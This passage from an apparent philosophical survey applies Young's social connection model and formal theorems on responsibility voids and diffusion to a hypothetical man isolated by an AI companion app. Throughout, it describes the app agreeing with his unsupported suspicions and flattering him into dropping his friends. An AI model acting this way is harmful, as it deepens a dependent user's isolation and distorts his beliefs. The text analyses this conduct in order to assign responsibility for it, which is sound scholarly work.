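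None of this makes the raters blameworthy. Singhal holds that only people and institutions can be accountable, and that how much each is accountable depends on what they knew, what authority they had and whether they could have stepped in. Someone who tapped a thumbs-up after a kind message knew nothing about the man, had no authority over what happened to him and could not have stepped in. The developer's staff who decided to train on that rating had all three to some degree. They could have asked raters which reply would leave a person better off in a month, or given less weight to ratings from people who used the app every night.

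Singhal admits that training transforms the judgements it takes in and sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor expected. When that happens, tracing a failure back through the model leads to people who could not have foreseen it, and Matthias's problem applies again. Excessive agreement is a poor example of such unexpected behaviour, because Voinea and colleagues and Osler all cite published research on chatbots that flatter their users. A developer that trains a model on approval in 2026 should expect the model to seek approval.

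## Philosophical arguments: responsibility for structures

Some of the people who contributed to the man's isolation did nothing that anyone would criticise. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that when we apply ordinary ideas of blame to such people, we either accuse them unfairly or excuse them altogether. She described a second kind of responsibility in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). She developed it in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005; full version 2006) and in the book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death.

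Her example in the 2003 lecture is Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A property company buys her run-down building in the city to turn it into condominiums. Sandy is glad to leave, because her bus commute takes more than three hours a day. But flats near the mall cost too much, and most of the cheaper suburban ones are on the far side of the city, so she spends her savings on a car. An agent goes out of his way to help her. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work. The landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords there usually do. She no longer has the money, and she and her children may become homeless.

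Nobody in the story cheats Sandy or breaks a rule. Professionals who want to live in the centre give investors a reason to fund conversions, and planners decided long ago where the transport would run. None of them could trace a particular decision to Sandy's eviction. Young denies that the eviction is simply bad luck, because anyone could predict that a city run this way would have too few decent, affordable homes. Young calls this structural injustice, which exists when the combined effect of many people's actions, within accepted rules, threatens large groups with domination or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or ample means to develop theirs.

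### Two models of responsibility

Young calls the usual approach to responsibility the liability model. People who use it look for someone whose conduct caused the harm, ask whether that person acted voluntarily and with enough knowledge, and assign blame or demand compensation. She includes strict liability in this model because it also holds a particular party responsible for a past event.

On her alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions help to produce an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, and finding one party guilty does not absolve the others. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, because the process that produces the injustice is still going on. People can fulfill it only by acting together, though they have considerable freedom in how they do so.

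The models also differ in their assumptions. A court that awards damages tries to put the victim back where they were before, which assumes that the earlier situation was acceptable. Young questions whether it was. If a landlord had unlawfully refused Sandy a flat because of her race, a court could compensate her, but there would still be too few affordable homes near the mall. Young keeps the liability model for wrongs like the landlord's and adds the second model for the shortage.

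### Is a conversation a structure?

Young wrote about cities and world markets, while the companion case begins with one man and an app. In the lecture, she says her concern is with "large scale or 'macro' structures". Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, notes that her 2011 book separates an interactive level of social relations from a structural one. By that standard, the man's chats belong to the interactive level, however many months they last.

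They do have some of the features that interested her. Young takes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the idea that people reproduce existing rules and resources by acting on them. She takes from Jean-Paul Sartre the idea that past actions leave lasting conditions for later ones, as an old decision about a motorway affects where people can live now. The app's memory has a similar effect on a small scale, since a complaint from the first month becomes part of the setting for the third. But a structure in her sense also involves social positions, such as tenant or landlord, that many people occupy and that limit or widen their options.

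Millions of people are in such a position as users of companion apps. Other users' ratings shaped the model the man talks to, and his ratings may shape the one they talk to next. Users keep this arrangement going by using the apps, much as home buyers do by buying homes.

A harm becomes structural to the extent that no one can prevent it alone. If one company ran the only companion app, even widespread harm from its memory feature could be traced to that company, and the liability model could deal with it. But several deployers may compete for the same users' time, investors may reward growth in use, users may expect a companion that remembers and agrees, and friends may follow the ordinary courtesy of not pressing someone who says no. Young describes factory owners who claim that they cannot pay decent wages because rivals would undercut them. A deployer could similarly claim that its users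 would leave for a more agreeable app. How much of the man's case falls under Young's theory depends on whether that claim is true, which is an empirical question.

### Dividing the duties

People can share a responsibility unequally. In the lecture, Young suggested that people work out their part by considering connection, power, privilege and interest. In later versions, she treated connection as the reason for having any responsibility at all and added collective ability to the list. Power is the capacity to influence the structure. Privilege means benefiting from the structure, which matters because those who benefit can usually adapt to change without serious loss. Interest means having a stake in change, and victims have the greatest stake. Collective ability comes from belonging to a group that can already act together, such as a union.

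| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man | Little beyond closing the app | Company in the evenings | The greatest of anyone | Very little while he is isolated |
| His friends | Some influence on his evenings, none on the app | None | Strong, since they have lost a friend | Good; they could compare notes |
| The deployer | Controls the memory feature and holds the records | Revenue from use | Mixed, because heavy use pays | Good, through trade bodies and its contract with the developer |
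| The developer | Decides how ratings shape the model | Licence fees | Mixed, for the same reason | Good, if it supplies several deployers |
| Investors | Indirect, through growth targets and votes | Returns | Weak unless scandal or lawsuits threaten | Good when large holders act together |
| Regulators | Can bind every company at once | None directly | A public duty more than a personal stake | Strong, especially with regulators elsewhere |

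The two companies and the regulators most clearly have the power to change the structure. Regulators, unlike the companies, can hold all competitors to the same minimum. In Young's example of labour standards, this means an employer who wants to treat workers decently need not fear less scrupulous rivals. If a rule covered all companion apps, the deployer could likewise no longer use the excuse that its users would go elsewhere.

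People with privilege usually also have power, but someone whose pension fund owns shares in the deployer gains slightly from the man's nightly hours on the app and has almost no say over it. Young sees affluent home buyers as similarly placed, and argues that they have a special responsibility to support organised efforts at reform because they would lose little from change. The pension saver might meet this responsibility by asking how the fund votes its shares.

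Interest is the most awkward of the four grounds. Young noticed that the people best able to change a structure often gain most from keeping it, and she concluded that weaker parties must put pressure on them. Beck objects that the grounds are vague and that Young gives no method for cases in which they conflict. In the companion case, though, the conflict seems fairly easy to resolve. A forward-looking duty exists to bring about a result, so it should fall most heavily on those who can achieve that result. The deployer's interest in heavy use may explain why it fails to act, but that interest does not reduce its duty.

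As for collective ability, the friends could make a few phone calls and find out what was happening, but they could change only how the man spent his evenings. Deployers could change the app for everyone by agreeing on a common standard for long-term use.

### Does taking part create the duty?

Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), argues that taking part in a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. Activists who campaign against the trade in rhino horn have generally never bought any, yet they do not seem mistaken in thinking they ought to act. The philosopher Maeve McKeown answered such cases by saying that the global economy connects everyone. Gunnemyr responds by imagining scientists who have lived for years cut off from that economy and who develop something that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories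 with little burden on anyone. They surely ought to share it, although they have no part in the clothing trade or any other.

Gunnemyr also finds a tension in Young's theory. Her four grounds for deciding what people should do about an injustice all concern what they are able to do, yet ability plays no part in deciding who has a responsibility.

Suppose a university researcher who has never used a companion app finds survey evidence that its users drop their friends. On Young's model she has no political responsibility for the problem, but it seems wrong to say that she may leave the results unpublished. Beck suggests in Young's defence that Young set out to explain only the responsibility that arises from connection. People without that connection may still have duties out of common humanity. This defence works, and it preserves a useful distinction between the researcher, who should publish,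 and the deployer, which owes the man more because it is helping to cause the harm.

The case against sufficiency is stronger. A clothing worker may lose her job if she joins a union, and a single parent with several badly paid jobs may have no time to campaign against the factories that make the family's clothes. Both take part in the industry. Young could reply that people have discretion over how they meet the responsibility, and Gunnemyr extends this to when they meet it. But some people never get a real opportunity to act. In his revised version, participation creates an obligation, but other duties can outweigh it, and people without a reasonable opportunity to act are excused.

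He suspects that participation only looks like the source of the duty. Most participants also cause the injustice to continue, are at fault for it, benefit from it, are able to reduce it, or have ties of community with its victims, and any of these can ground a duty. These grounds fit the companion case better than participation alone. The deployer contributes to the harm, profits from it and can reduce it. The friends' main reason to call the man is that they are his friends, which would hold even if they had played no part in his withdrawal.

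### What a dependent user owes

Young assigns some of the responsibility to victims. She argues that clothing workers have the strongest interest in better conditions, along with knowledge and contacts that outsiders lack. Employer-sponsored monitoring schemes that leave workers out often fail or even harm them. Carol Gould objected that giving victims such duties comes close to blaming them. Young answered that political responsibility involves no blame. Gunnemyr finds this inadequate because Young also says that people who do nothing deserve criticism, and criticising someone who is trapped is hardly better than blaming them.

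Both of Young's reasons are weaker for a dependent user than for a clothing worker. A worker can see the blocked fire exit, but the man has only a dim sense of the trend in his life. Clothing workers often have colleagues beside them, whereas a companion user is alone with the app and may not know anyone else is in the same position. The dependency also gradually reduces the contacts and confidence he would need to organise anything.

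On Gunnemyr's version, the man could be excused in the sixth month but acquire a responsibility later, if he recovers and has a reasonable chance to act. By then he would know things about the loop that usage records don't contain, such as what he told himself when he turned down an invitation. He would have some reason to tell other users or a regulator. Even so, it would be fairer for the companies to seek out former users than to wait for them to come forward.

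### Letting powerful actors off

The opposite worry is that Young is too lenient with the powerful. She holds that nobody deserves blame for the structural outcome itself, though individuals may deserve it for specific wrongs. She also avoids assigning blame for the practical reason that people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, which makes it harder for them to work together.

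Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the 2011 book, replied that someone who puts off a forward-looking responsibility for too long becomes blameworthy. Beck agrees, and also doubts the practical argument. Many people now know how they are connected to exploitative work or climate change, he writes, and blame may move them more than gentle language does. Young's theory can still hold if Nussbaum is right. Gunnemyr compares the responsibility to that of a new chief executive, who has to deal with financial trouble that began before she arrived and can be blamed if she ignores it. Her duty still did not arise from any fault of her own, which is what Young mainly wanted to show.

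Beck goes further and rejects the sharp division between the two models. A court should take poverty into account when a hungry person steals food, so judgements of liability must also consider background conditions. The law forbids future harms as well as punishing past ones. Two parents who neglect a child share liability for what happens, so shared responsibility is not unique to structural cases. Beck instead distinguishes interactional from structural responsibility. Interactional responsibility concerns how people and organisations treat those they deal with directly, while structural responsibility concerns changing the conditions in which they all deal with one another. Both kinds can look backward or forward, and both can involve blame.

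The deployer has both kinds of responsibility. It answers to the man for what its memory feature does to him, and it also helps shape the market in which companion apps compete. Beck criticises Young for neglecting companies and governments as bearers of structural responsibility. He thinks the most important part of this responsibility for large companies is to refrain from sabotaging good legislation. A deployer could therefore redesign its own app with great care and still deserve blame for paying lobbyists to defeat a rule requiring its rivals to do the same.

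In *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, Guljar (2026) defends Young in a different way. He accepts that letting everyone go unpunished is intolerable, and proposes "transformative sanctions", which are penalties justified by their disruption of an unjust structure rather than by what a person or company deserves for past conduct. If fines on deployers were likely to end a harmful form of competition, that would count in their favour even if nobody could prove who had harmed whom. The danger is that a company pays heavily for doing what was normal and lawful at the time, and Guljar grants that the idea needs further procedural safeguards.

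### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

McKeown answers the worry about powerful actors by sorting structural injustices according to what those actors could have done. Branford and Kraft (2026) explain her three classes in *The Benchmark Trap*. A pure structural injustice results from people acting acceptably, without ill intent or a plan to exploit the situation. An avoidable one continues because powerful agents could change the structure but do not. In a deliberate one, powerful agents keep the unjust conditions in place for their own gain. Young treated homelessness simply as a structural injustice, but McKeown calls it avoidable because rich states could end it. She classes sweatshops as deliberate because multinational companies lobby governments to keep wages low and threaten to take their business elsewhere.

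The same dependency spiral could belong to any of these classes, depending on the facts.

| Class | Facts that would place a dependency spiral in it |
| --- | --- |
| Pure | No company or regulator had reason to expect the loop, or any change within their power would only have sent users to a worse app |
| Avoidable | The records showed users withdrawing from their friends, a workable safer design existed, and those who could have introduced or required it did nothing |
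| Deliberate | Managers knew that isolation increased use and kept the feature for that reason, or the company lobbied against a rule that would have reduced the harm |

The relevant evidence is therefore mostly about companies and regulators, such as what their records showed, which alternatives they had tested and what managers wrote to one another. The class can change as this evidence builds up, and it can look different depending on which actor is considered. If competition prevents any single deployer from acting, no deployer can end the spiral alone, but a regulator with authority over all of them may be able to.

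McKeown argues that powerful agents have a moral responsibility to change the structure in avoidable and deliberate cases. A dependency spiral that nobody is to blame for would therefore have to be close to a pure case, which is harder to claim once researchers have described the loop and companies hold the data that would reveal it.

### Applications to AI

Philosophers have applied Young's ideas to AI mainly in cases of bias and unequal power. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) argues that bias in AI is a structural injustice, which arises when AI systems combine with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. Its main example is health care. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people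 and is about as severe. Researchers who want to build a medical AI system need money and digital records, so they tend to choose diseases that already have both. Each choice is understandable, but together they further disadvantage patients whose diseases were already underfunded. Adjusting the algorithm afterwards cannot fix this, because the problem began with the choice of disease.

Lin and Chen use Young's four grounds to divide the work of reform. Leaders of technology companies and governments have power, people who benefit from the current arrangement have privilege, disadvantaged groups have an interest in change and knowledge of what needs changing, and members of influential groups have collective ability. Young's theory fits bias better than it fits the companion case, because bias disadvantages whole social groups and many actors contribute to it. But Lin and Chen extend responsibility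 to nearly everyone, including ordinary people who use AI services, and it is hard to say what would count as a patient neglecting that responsibility.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) presents a formal model of mortgage lending in which inequality can grow without any biased decision. Each applicant has a probability *p* of repaying on time, and the lender approves everyone above a single threshold, regardless of group. Paying on time raises an approved borrower's future probability of repaying by *k*, and paying late lowers it by *ck*, where *c* is the severity of the penalty. The expected change for an approved borrower is therefore *kp* − *ck*(1 − *p*), as long as the result stays between 0 and 1.

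If *c* is 1, a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying can expect to gain 0.8*k*, and one with a 60% chance can expect to gain 0.2*k*. The lender treats them identically, but the expected gap between them grows by 0.6*k*. Halving the penalty changes the expected gains to 0.85*k* and 0.4*k*, so the gap grows by only 0.45*k*. Zhang and Hosoi prove that under certain conditions every possible threshold either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other. A more careful lender would not prevent this outcome, but whoever sets the penalties could reduce it. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how loans affect people's finances, so it shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

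Branford and Kraft apply McKeown's classes to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. They argue that the race for high scores pushes aside small laboratories and work on languages that the main tests ignore, even though most researchers only want good measurements. No single actor created the race, but they class it as an avoidable structural injustice rather than a pure one because the harms are now foreseeable and the best-funded laboratories have the influence to change how the field tests its systems. However, they infer this influence from the laboratories' prominence, and a laboratory that ignored the tests might change very little if its rivals kept advertising their scores. A lone deployer that makes its AI companion less agreeable might also change very little.

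### Watching over the system

In a conference talk in July, Russell (2026) proposed replacing Young's contrast between looking forward and looking backward with "duties of superintendence". These are duties to monitor, evaluate and manage social systems so that they meet the demands of justice. Citizens and institutions both have these duties, but they fall especially on states and other powerful actors whose job is to regulate social life. People can fairly blame those who neglect them, even if no individual is culpable for directly causing the unjust outcome.

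On this view, a regulator that never asked deployers how their users' habits change over months could be to blame for the man's isolation, although it had no dealings with him or the app. A deployer that gave nobody the job of checking for such changes could also be to blame. Thompson's named monitors would work inside organisations, but Russell's duties also cover systems with no one in charge, such as a market of competing apps. Russell's duties involve little for the dependent user, who has only the share of one citizen among millions.

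The proposal leaves open how much monitoring is enough. Friends who logged the man's evenings would be intruding on him, and it would be worse for a regulator to read his chats. Aggregate usage figures would be less intrusive, but the companies hold them. Until a regulator obtains them, it can do little to supervise, and most of the duty stays with the companies.

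## Formal proofs about when nobody, or everybody, is responsible

Whether anyone could have prevented a harm is partly a question of logic, and some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to answer it with proofs. They describe an interaction as a game in which each player has a set of possible moves and every combination of moves leads to an outcome. They then define responsibility precisely and work out in which games nobody can be responsible, or several players must be. A proof can show exactly which features of a situation leave nobody responsible, but it can't establish that the definition is right or that a man's evenings with a companion app resemble the game.

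### Three conditions

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person acted autonomously, the conduct was a cause of the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. These are close to the informal conditions for blame. They leave out knowledge because they assume that players know what every combination of moves leads to and are unsure only about what the others will do.

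For causation they use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), the same legal test under which each of the three passers-by counted as a cause of the trapped man's fate. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré first stated it in 1959. Under this test, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that were all present and together sufficed for the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without that cause. If three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two would have been enough, all three caused the rescue.

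The third condition depends on a move's "avoidance potential", Braham and van Hees's term for, roughly, the chance that the move will not be a cause of the outcome. A player who caused a harm is responsible for it if some other reasonable move had a higher avoidance potential, even if the player could not have stopped the harm. If two snipers shoot the same victim and either bullet would have killed him, neither could have saved him by holding fire, but each could have avoided being a cause of his death, so both are responsible.

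### Two cases with a user and an app

This definition gives opposite verdicts in two small cases. Both treat the app, for the moment, as a player like the man.

In the case of the unchecked suspicion, the man thinks a friend has mocked him behind his back. He can ask the friend about it or keep quiet, and the app can question the suspicion or agree with it. He will break off the friendship only if he keeps quiet and the app agrees, and that is what happens. Both choices were causes of the break, because they were enough together and neither was enough alone. The man could have made sure he didn't contribute to a break by asking his friend, and the app could have done so by questioning the suspicion, whatever the other did, so both are responsible.

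In the case of the misread message, the man writes that he is done with everyone. He may mean it literally or be exaggerating, and the app has to guess.

| | App reads it literally | App reads it as exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man means it literally | He is understood | It misses his distress |
| The man is exaggerating | It sends him a helpline number for a joke | He is understood |

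Suppose the man and the app each assign equal probability to the other's two choices, and their choices don't match. Both choices caused the mismatch under the NESS test. But the man had a one in two chance of avoiding it whichever way he used the phrase, and the app had the same chance whichever way it read him. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the mismatch. The case is modelled on an example in Braham and van Hees's *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), in which two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. One waits at Grand Central Station and the other at Café Central. Each is responsible for where he went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, which makes that failure a responsibility void.

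By the replacement test, a careful man or a careful app would have saved the friendship, while careful players could still have misread each other. But small changes to the misread message case can remove its void. Suppose that, according to the deployer's records, 70% of users who write such a sentence mean it literally. Reading it literally then has an avoidance potential of 0.7, and reading it as exaggeration has 0.3. An app that treats a real cry for help as a joke is responsible for the mismatch, while one that sends a helpline number to a joker is not, because it chose the likelier reading. An extra option can also remove the void, such as letting the app ask the man what he means, just as the friends could have phoned each other.

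### Voting procedures and their voids

Philip Pettit argued that a void can also arise when people confer openly and vote honestly. In his example, three workers decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. Under their rules, they will buy it only if a majority says yes to each of three questions.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Should they give up the pay? |
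| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rules |

Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. It also committed List's three managers to a view they all rejected, but Pettit was interested in blame. If the workers' spouses complain about the lost pay, each worker can truthfully say he was against it. Pettit concluded that the spouses can blame only the group.

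Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have voted no on all three questions and so ensured that he did not contribute to the decision. If that was reasonable, all three workers are responsible. Such tactical voting may be acceptable when people disagree about values or interests, but it is harder to defend when they vote as experts on matters of fact. An engineer asked whether the memory feature brings users back more often, for example, should answer truthfully. Pettit's void remains in these cases, so a company that divides a decision into technical questions can leave none of its staff responsible, though the company itself may still be answerable as a group agent.

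Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, look for procedures that exclude responsibility voids when members may vote any way they like. Each member votes yes or no on several criteria, a threshold settles the group's view on each criterion, and a fixed rule turns those views into a decision. A member is not responsible for the decision if his vote "maximally avoids" it, meaning that no other vote would avoid the decision in every case where his does and in at least one more. They prove that a procedure excludes voids for a decision exactly when no vote that maximally avoids the decision supports it.

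It is easier to check whether each criterion always counts in the same direction. If they all do, there can be no void. The pay vote meets this condition, because a yes to any of the three questions can only favour the sacrifice.

Their example of a real void is a vote by three experts on a farming policy. The policy should pass if it creates no serious inequality among farmers and produces a food surplus exactly when society needs one. A yes on the surplus therefore counts for or against the policy, depending on the need. If all three experts say that the policy will create no serious inequality and will produce a surplus, but that society doesn't need one, the policy fails. An expert who wanted it to pass could have changed his answer about the surplus or the need, but either change would have backfired with some combinations of the other experts' votes. No expert had a clearly better vote,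 so none is responsible for the rejection.

Whether some of the app's replies help or harm also depends on the context. Encouraging a quiet evening is kind to a man who has been out all week but bad for one who has seen nobody for a month. Duijf and Van De Putte's results cover groups of at least three voters who know nothing about one another's votes, so they don't apply directly to a conversation. But they do suggest a practical remedy, which is to have the system keep track of how often the man goes out so that it has a better basis for choosing its reply.

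A drawback of excluding every void is that responsibility can be fragmented, which Braham and van Hees define as different people being responsible for different features of an outcome. In their example, a committee has to choose between Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chair's vote decides it for Ben. The committee member who backed Alice is responsible for the fact that a social choice theorist got the job, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. She is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because voting for Alice was the best way to avoid it. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both features.

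Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with no voids and no fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. A group without a dictator can therefore rule out voids only by accepting that different people will sometimes be responsible for different features. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes. It shows only that some combination of moves leads to a void or to fragmentation, not how often this happens.

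Fragmentation seems tolerable in the companion case. The developer might be responsible for the man's growing certainty that his friends had wronged him, and the deployer for the hours he spent on the app. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, but they warn that it leads to disputes about which feature matters more. Each company would have a motive to start such a dispute.

### Decisions made in turn

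Conversations proceed in turns, and each side can usually see what the other has just done. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study yes-or-no decisions in which players know everything that has happened so far. Under their definition, which is stricter than Braham and van Hees's, a player is responsible for an outcome only if the player at some point had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. They use "responsibility gap" more narrowly than most philosophers, to mean outcomes for which no single player is responsible in this sense. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes these gaps, which come from the design of a procedure, from those that arise because an AI system is not a moral agent.

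One of Naumov and Tao's examples is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The president has to give the order, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If an officer refuses, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. The same reasoning applies to the unchecked suspicion. Either the man or the app could have saved the friendship, but neither could have guaranteed its end. The only responsibility gap therefore occurs if the friendship survives, when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

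Naumov and Tao define a dictator at a given moment as a player who can guarantee, from then on, either a yes or a no, whichever they choose. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every possible course of events passes through a moment when somebody is a dictator. The dictator may be a different person in each course of events, and no actual election is needed. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

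The main idea of the proof is to look at the first moment when anyone can guarantee an answer in a procedure with no gaps. Suppose Ann can then guarantee a no but not a yes. If she holds out for a no, the others can act so that she never becomes able to guarantee a yes. Nobody else can guarantee a yes either, because two people cannot hold opposite guarantees at the same time. The decision is then no, and nobody could have guaranteed a yes at any point. That would be a gap, so Ann must have been able to guarantee both answers.

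In another example, a university dean can either settle a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have guaranteed either answer and no committee member can. This formalizes Porter's argument that responsibility traces back to the person who delegated a task, but it applies only if that person could have settled the matter alone.

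The equivalence between gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships holds only under these assumptions. Naumov and Tao show that it fails if there is a third possible answer. It also fails if some moves are hidden, as when Alice holds out two straws and Bob has to pick one. If Bob picks the losing straw, it seems wrong to blame him, even though the other would have won. For such cases, they hold a player responsible only if the player also knew which strategy would have worked.

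*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which too many people are responsible. It defines diffusion as the possibility of an outcome for which at least two players are responsible. If the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto. The definition covers only who had the power to prevent an outcome. Whether people or AI agents take less care when they share that power is an empirical question.

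A formal proof shows that when two players move in turn and see each other's moves, the only way to prevent diffusion of responsibility is for one of them to be a dictator from the start. With more players, any procedure that prevents it must be an elected dictatorship, in which the players choose one of them to decide alone. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote by paper ballot, because the voters choose at the same time.

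Neither the man nor the company behind the app can alone determine whether his friendships survive. If the theorem applies to them, some outcomes must have two responsible parties. Blaming exactly one party for every harm of this kind will sometimes mean excusing someone who could have prevented it.

### When the developer moves first

So far the app has counted as a player, although it fails the condition of agency. If we simply removed it from the list of responsible parties, the man in the unchecked suspicion would be the only one responsible for a harm that also required the app's agreement. This problem arises because the game starts too late. Braham and van Hees point out that the choice of game affects who can be responsible. A committee member who voted against a bad decision looks innocent if the game begins with the vote, but he may be responsible if it begins when he agreed to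 join, because without him the vote might never have taken place.

The app's replies follow from choices its developer made earlier, so the game should begin with those choices. In the unchecked suspicion case, the developer first decides whether the model will question or agree with unsupported suspicions, and the man then decides whether to ask his friend. A model trained to question suspicions would have saved the friendship whatever the man did. The developer and the man are therefore both responsible. By the sixth month, though, asking would mean calling someone he has not spoken to since the spring. If that is no longer reasonable to expect of him, only the developer is responsible.

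Whether anyone is responsible for the misread message depends on the developer's options. Suppose the model can only read the sentence literally or as exaggeration, and the developer has no evidence about which meaning is more common. Then the responsibility void remains. The man isn't responsible either, because he doesn't know which reading the developer chose, which puts him in the same position as Bob with the straws. But if the developer could have trained the model to ask when it is unsure, the developer is responsible for the mismatch. This assumes that asking was reasonable, since a companion that asked about every figure of speech would be tiresome.

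| Who counts as a player | Unchecked suspicion | Misread message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man and the app | Both are responsible | Neither is |
| The man, with the app as part of the background | The man is | Nobody is |
| The developer first, then the man | Both are, or only the developer once the man cannot reasonably ask | The developer is, if it could have trained the model to ask |

Perhaps no single one of the hundreds of replies in the companion case could have kept the man from withdrawing, but the party that controls them all may have been able to. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) illustrates this with three factories on three lakes. The first factory must dump its waste in lake A or B, then the second in B or C, then the third in A or C. The fish die in any lake that receives two loads. If the first picks A and the second picks C, the third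 will kill fish whichever lake it picks, and none of the three ever had a way to guarantee that all the fish would live.

If one company owns the second and third factories, it can always use the two lakes that are still clean, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Owning the first and second factories would not be enough, because the third still moves last. Likewise, if neither of the two companies behind the app could have broken the man's loop alone, but they could have done so together, dividing the work between them created a gap in responsibility that a single company would not have had.

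Mohsen and Naumov regard shared responsibility as a safeguard, because if one player makes a mistake, another could still have prevented the harm. They say that a procedure has peer *k*-oversight if at least *k* players are responsible for every harmful outcome. Two-oversight is therefore close to what Naumov and Tao call diffusion and treat as a problem. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* players also achieves it. A developer and a deployer could provide two-oversight without a third party, if control can be divided so that each could stop the loop alone.

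In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who is responsible when a gap remains. In one of their examples, two factories on a river each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. If the first factory dumps its load, the fish die whatever the second does. The first is still not responsible under the strict definition, because it could not have guaranteed that the second wouldn't dump its own load. The snipers' rule gives a more sensible answer, since the first factory could at least have avoided being a cause.

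Jiang and Naumov keep the strict definition and add a second level. If the first factory had not dumped its load, the second would have had full control and would have been responsible for any deaths. The first is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. In their everyday example, a conference chair assigns nobody to review a paper, so no reviewer has failed in a duty, and the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is at fault. A deployer that assigns nobody to monitor long-term use is in the same position as the chair.

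Jiang and Naumov also prove that when *n* players move once each in turn, somebody is always responsible for a violation at order *n* or below. If the developer, the deployer and the man each made one choice, somebody would be responsible by the third order. But real conversations involve repeated moves, and for those they cite a weaker result by Qi Shi, in which the guaranteed order is one less than the number of possible endings. Ten messages from each side, with two options for every message, have 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 possible endings, so the result guarantees only that somebody is responsible by order 1,048,575, which is too high to be useful. Treating the developer's training decisions as one early move keeps the game small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

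In most of these games, the players know the result of every combination of moves, but a developer could object that it did not know where its early move would lead. The impossibility theorem in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) shows that, within the paper's formal model, a common assumption about responsibility fails once the autonomy of AI agents passes a computable threshold. The assumption is that for any important outcome, at least one identifiable agent was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear meaningful responsibility. How much a developer's ignorance excuses it depends on what it needed to know. By Voinea and colleagues' standard, a developer that could foresee the general kind of harm is not excused by failing to foresee this man's case.

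### Dividing responsibility by degree

Most of these definitions make a player either responsible or not. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead calculates shares of responsibility using the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes. If both had braked, the first car would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the probability of a crash would have been 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6). That leaves 0.88 to divide between the two cars.

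Each car's share is the average amount by which its failure to brake raised the chance of a crash. The first car's failure raises the chance from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not. These increases are 0.48 and 0.8, so the first car's share is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop.

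The method can be applied to the case of the unchecked suspicion, with the developer as a player. Let *m* be the chance that the friendship would still have ended if the man alone had taken care, and *d* the chance if the developer alone had. If the two precautions fail independently, the man's share is ½(1 − *m*)(1 + *d*) and the developer's is ½(1 − *d*)(1 + *m*). In the invented numbers below, *d* stays at 0.2 while the man's precaution becomes less likely to work.

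| | *m* | The man's share | The developer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First month | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Sixth month | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The developer behaves the same way in both months, but its share rises because the man has become less able to help himself. Floridi's examples of the cyclists and boats suggested a similar shift from the man to the companies. Mu and Najib say they do not aim to formalise moral responsibility, so these are shares of causal influence, and a large share does not prove that a company is to blame. Real values for *m* and *d* would require evidence about how much a phone call to a friend, or a less agreeable model, changes what happens to people like him.

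## Simulations and chat logs: how false beliefs build up between user and chatbot

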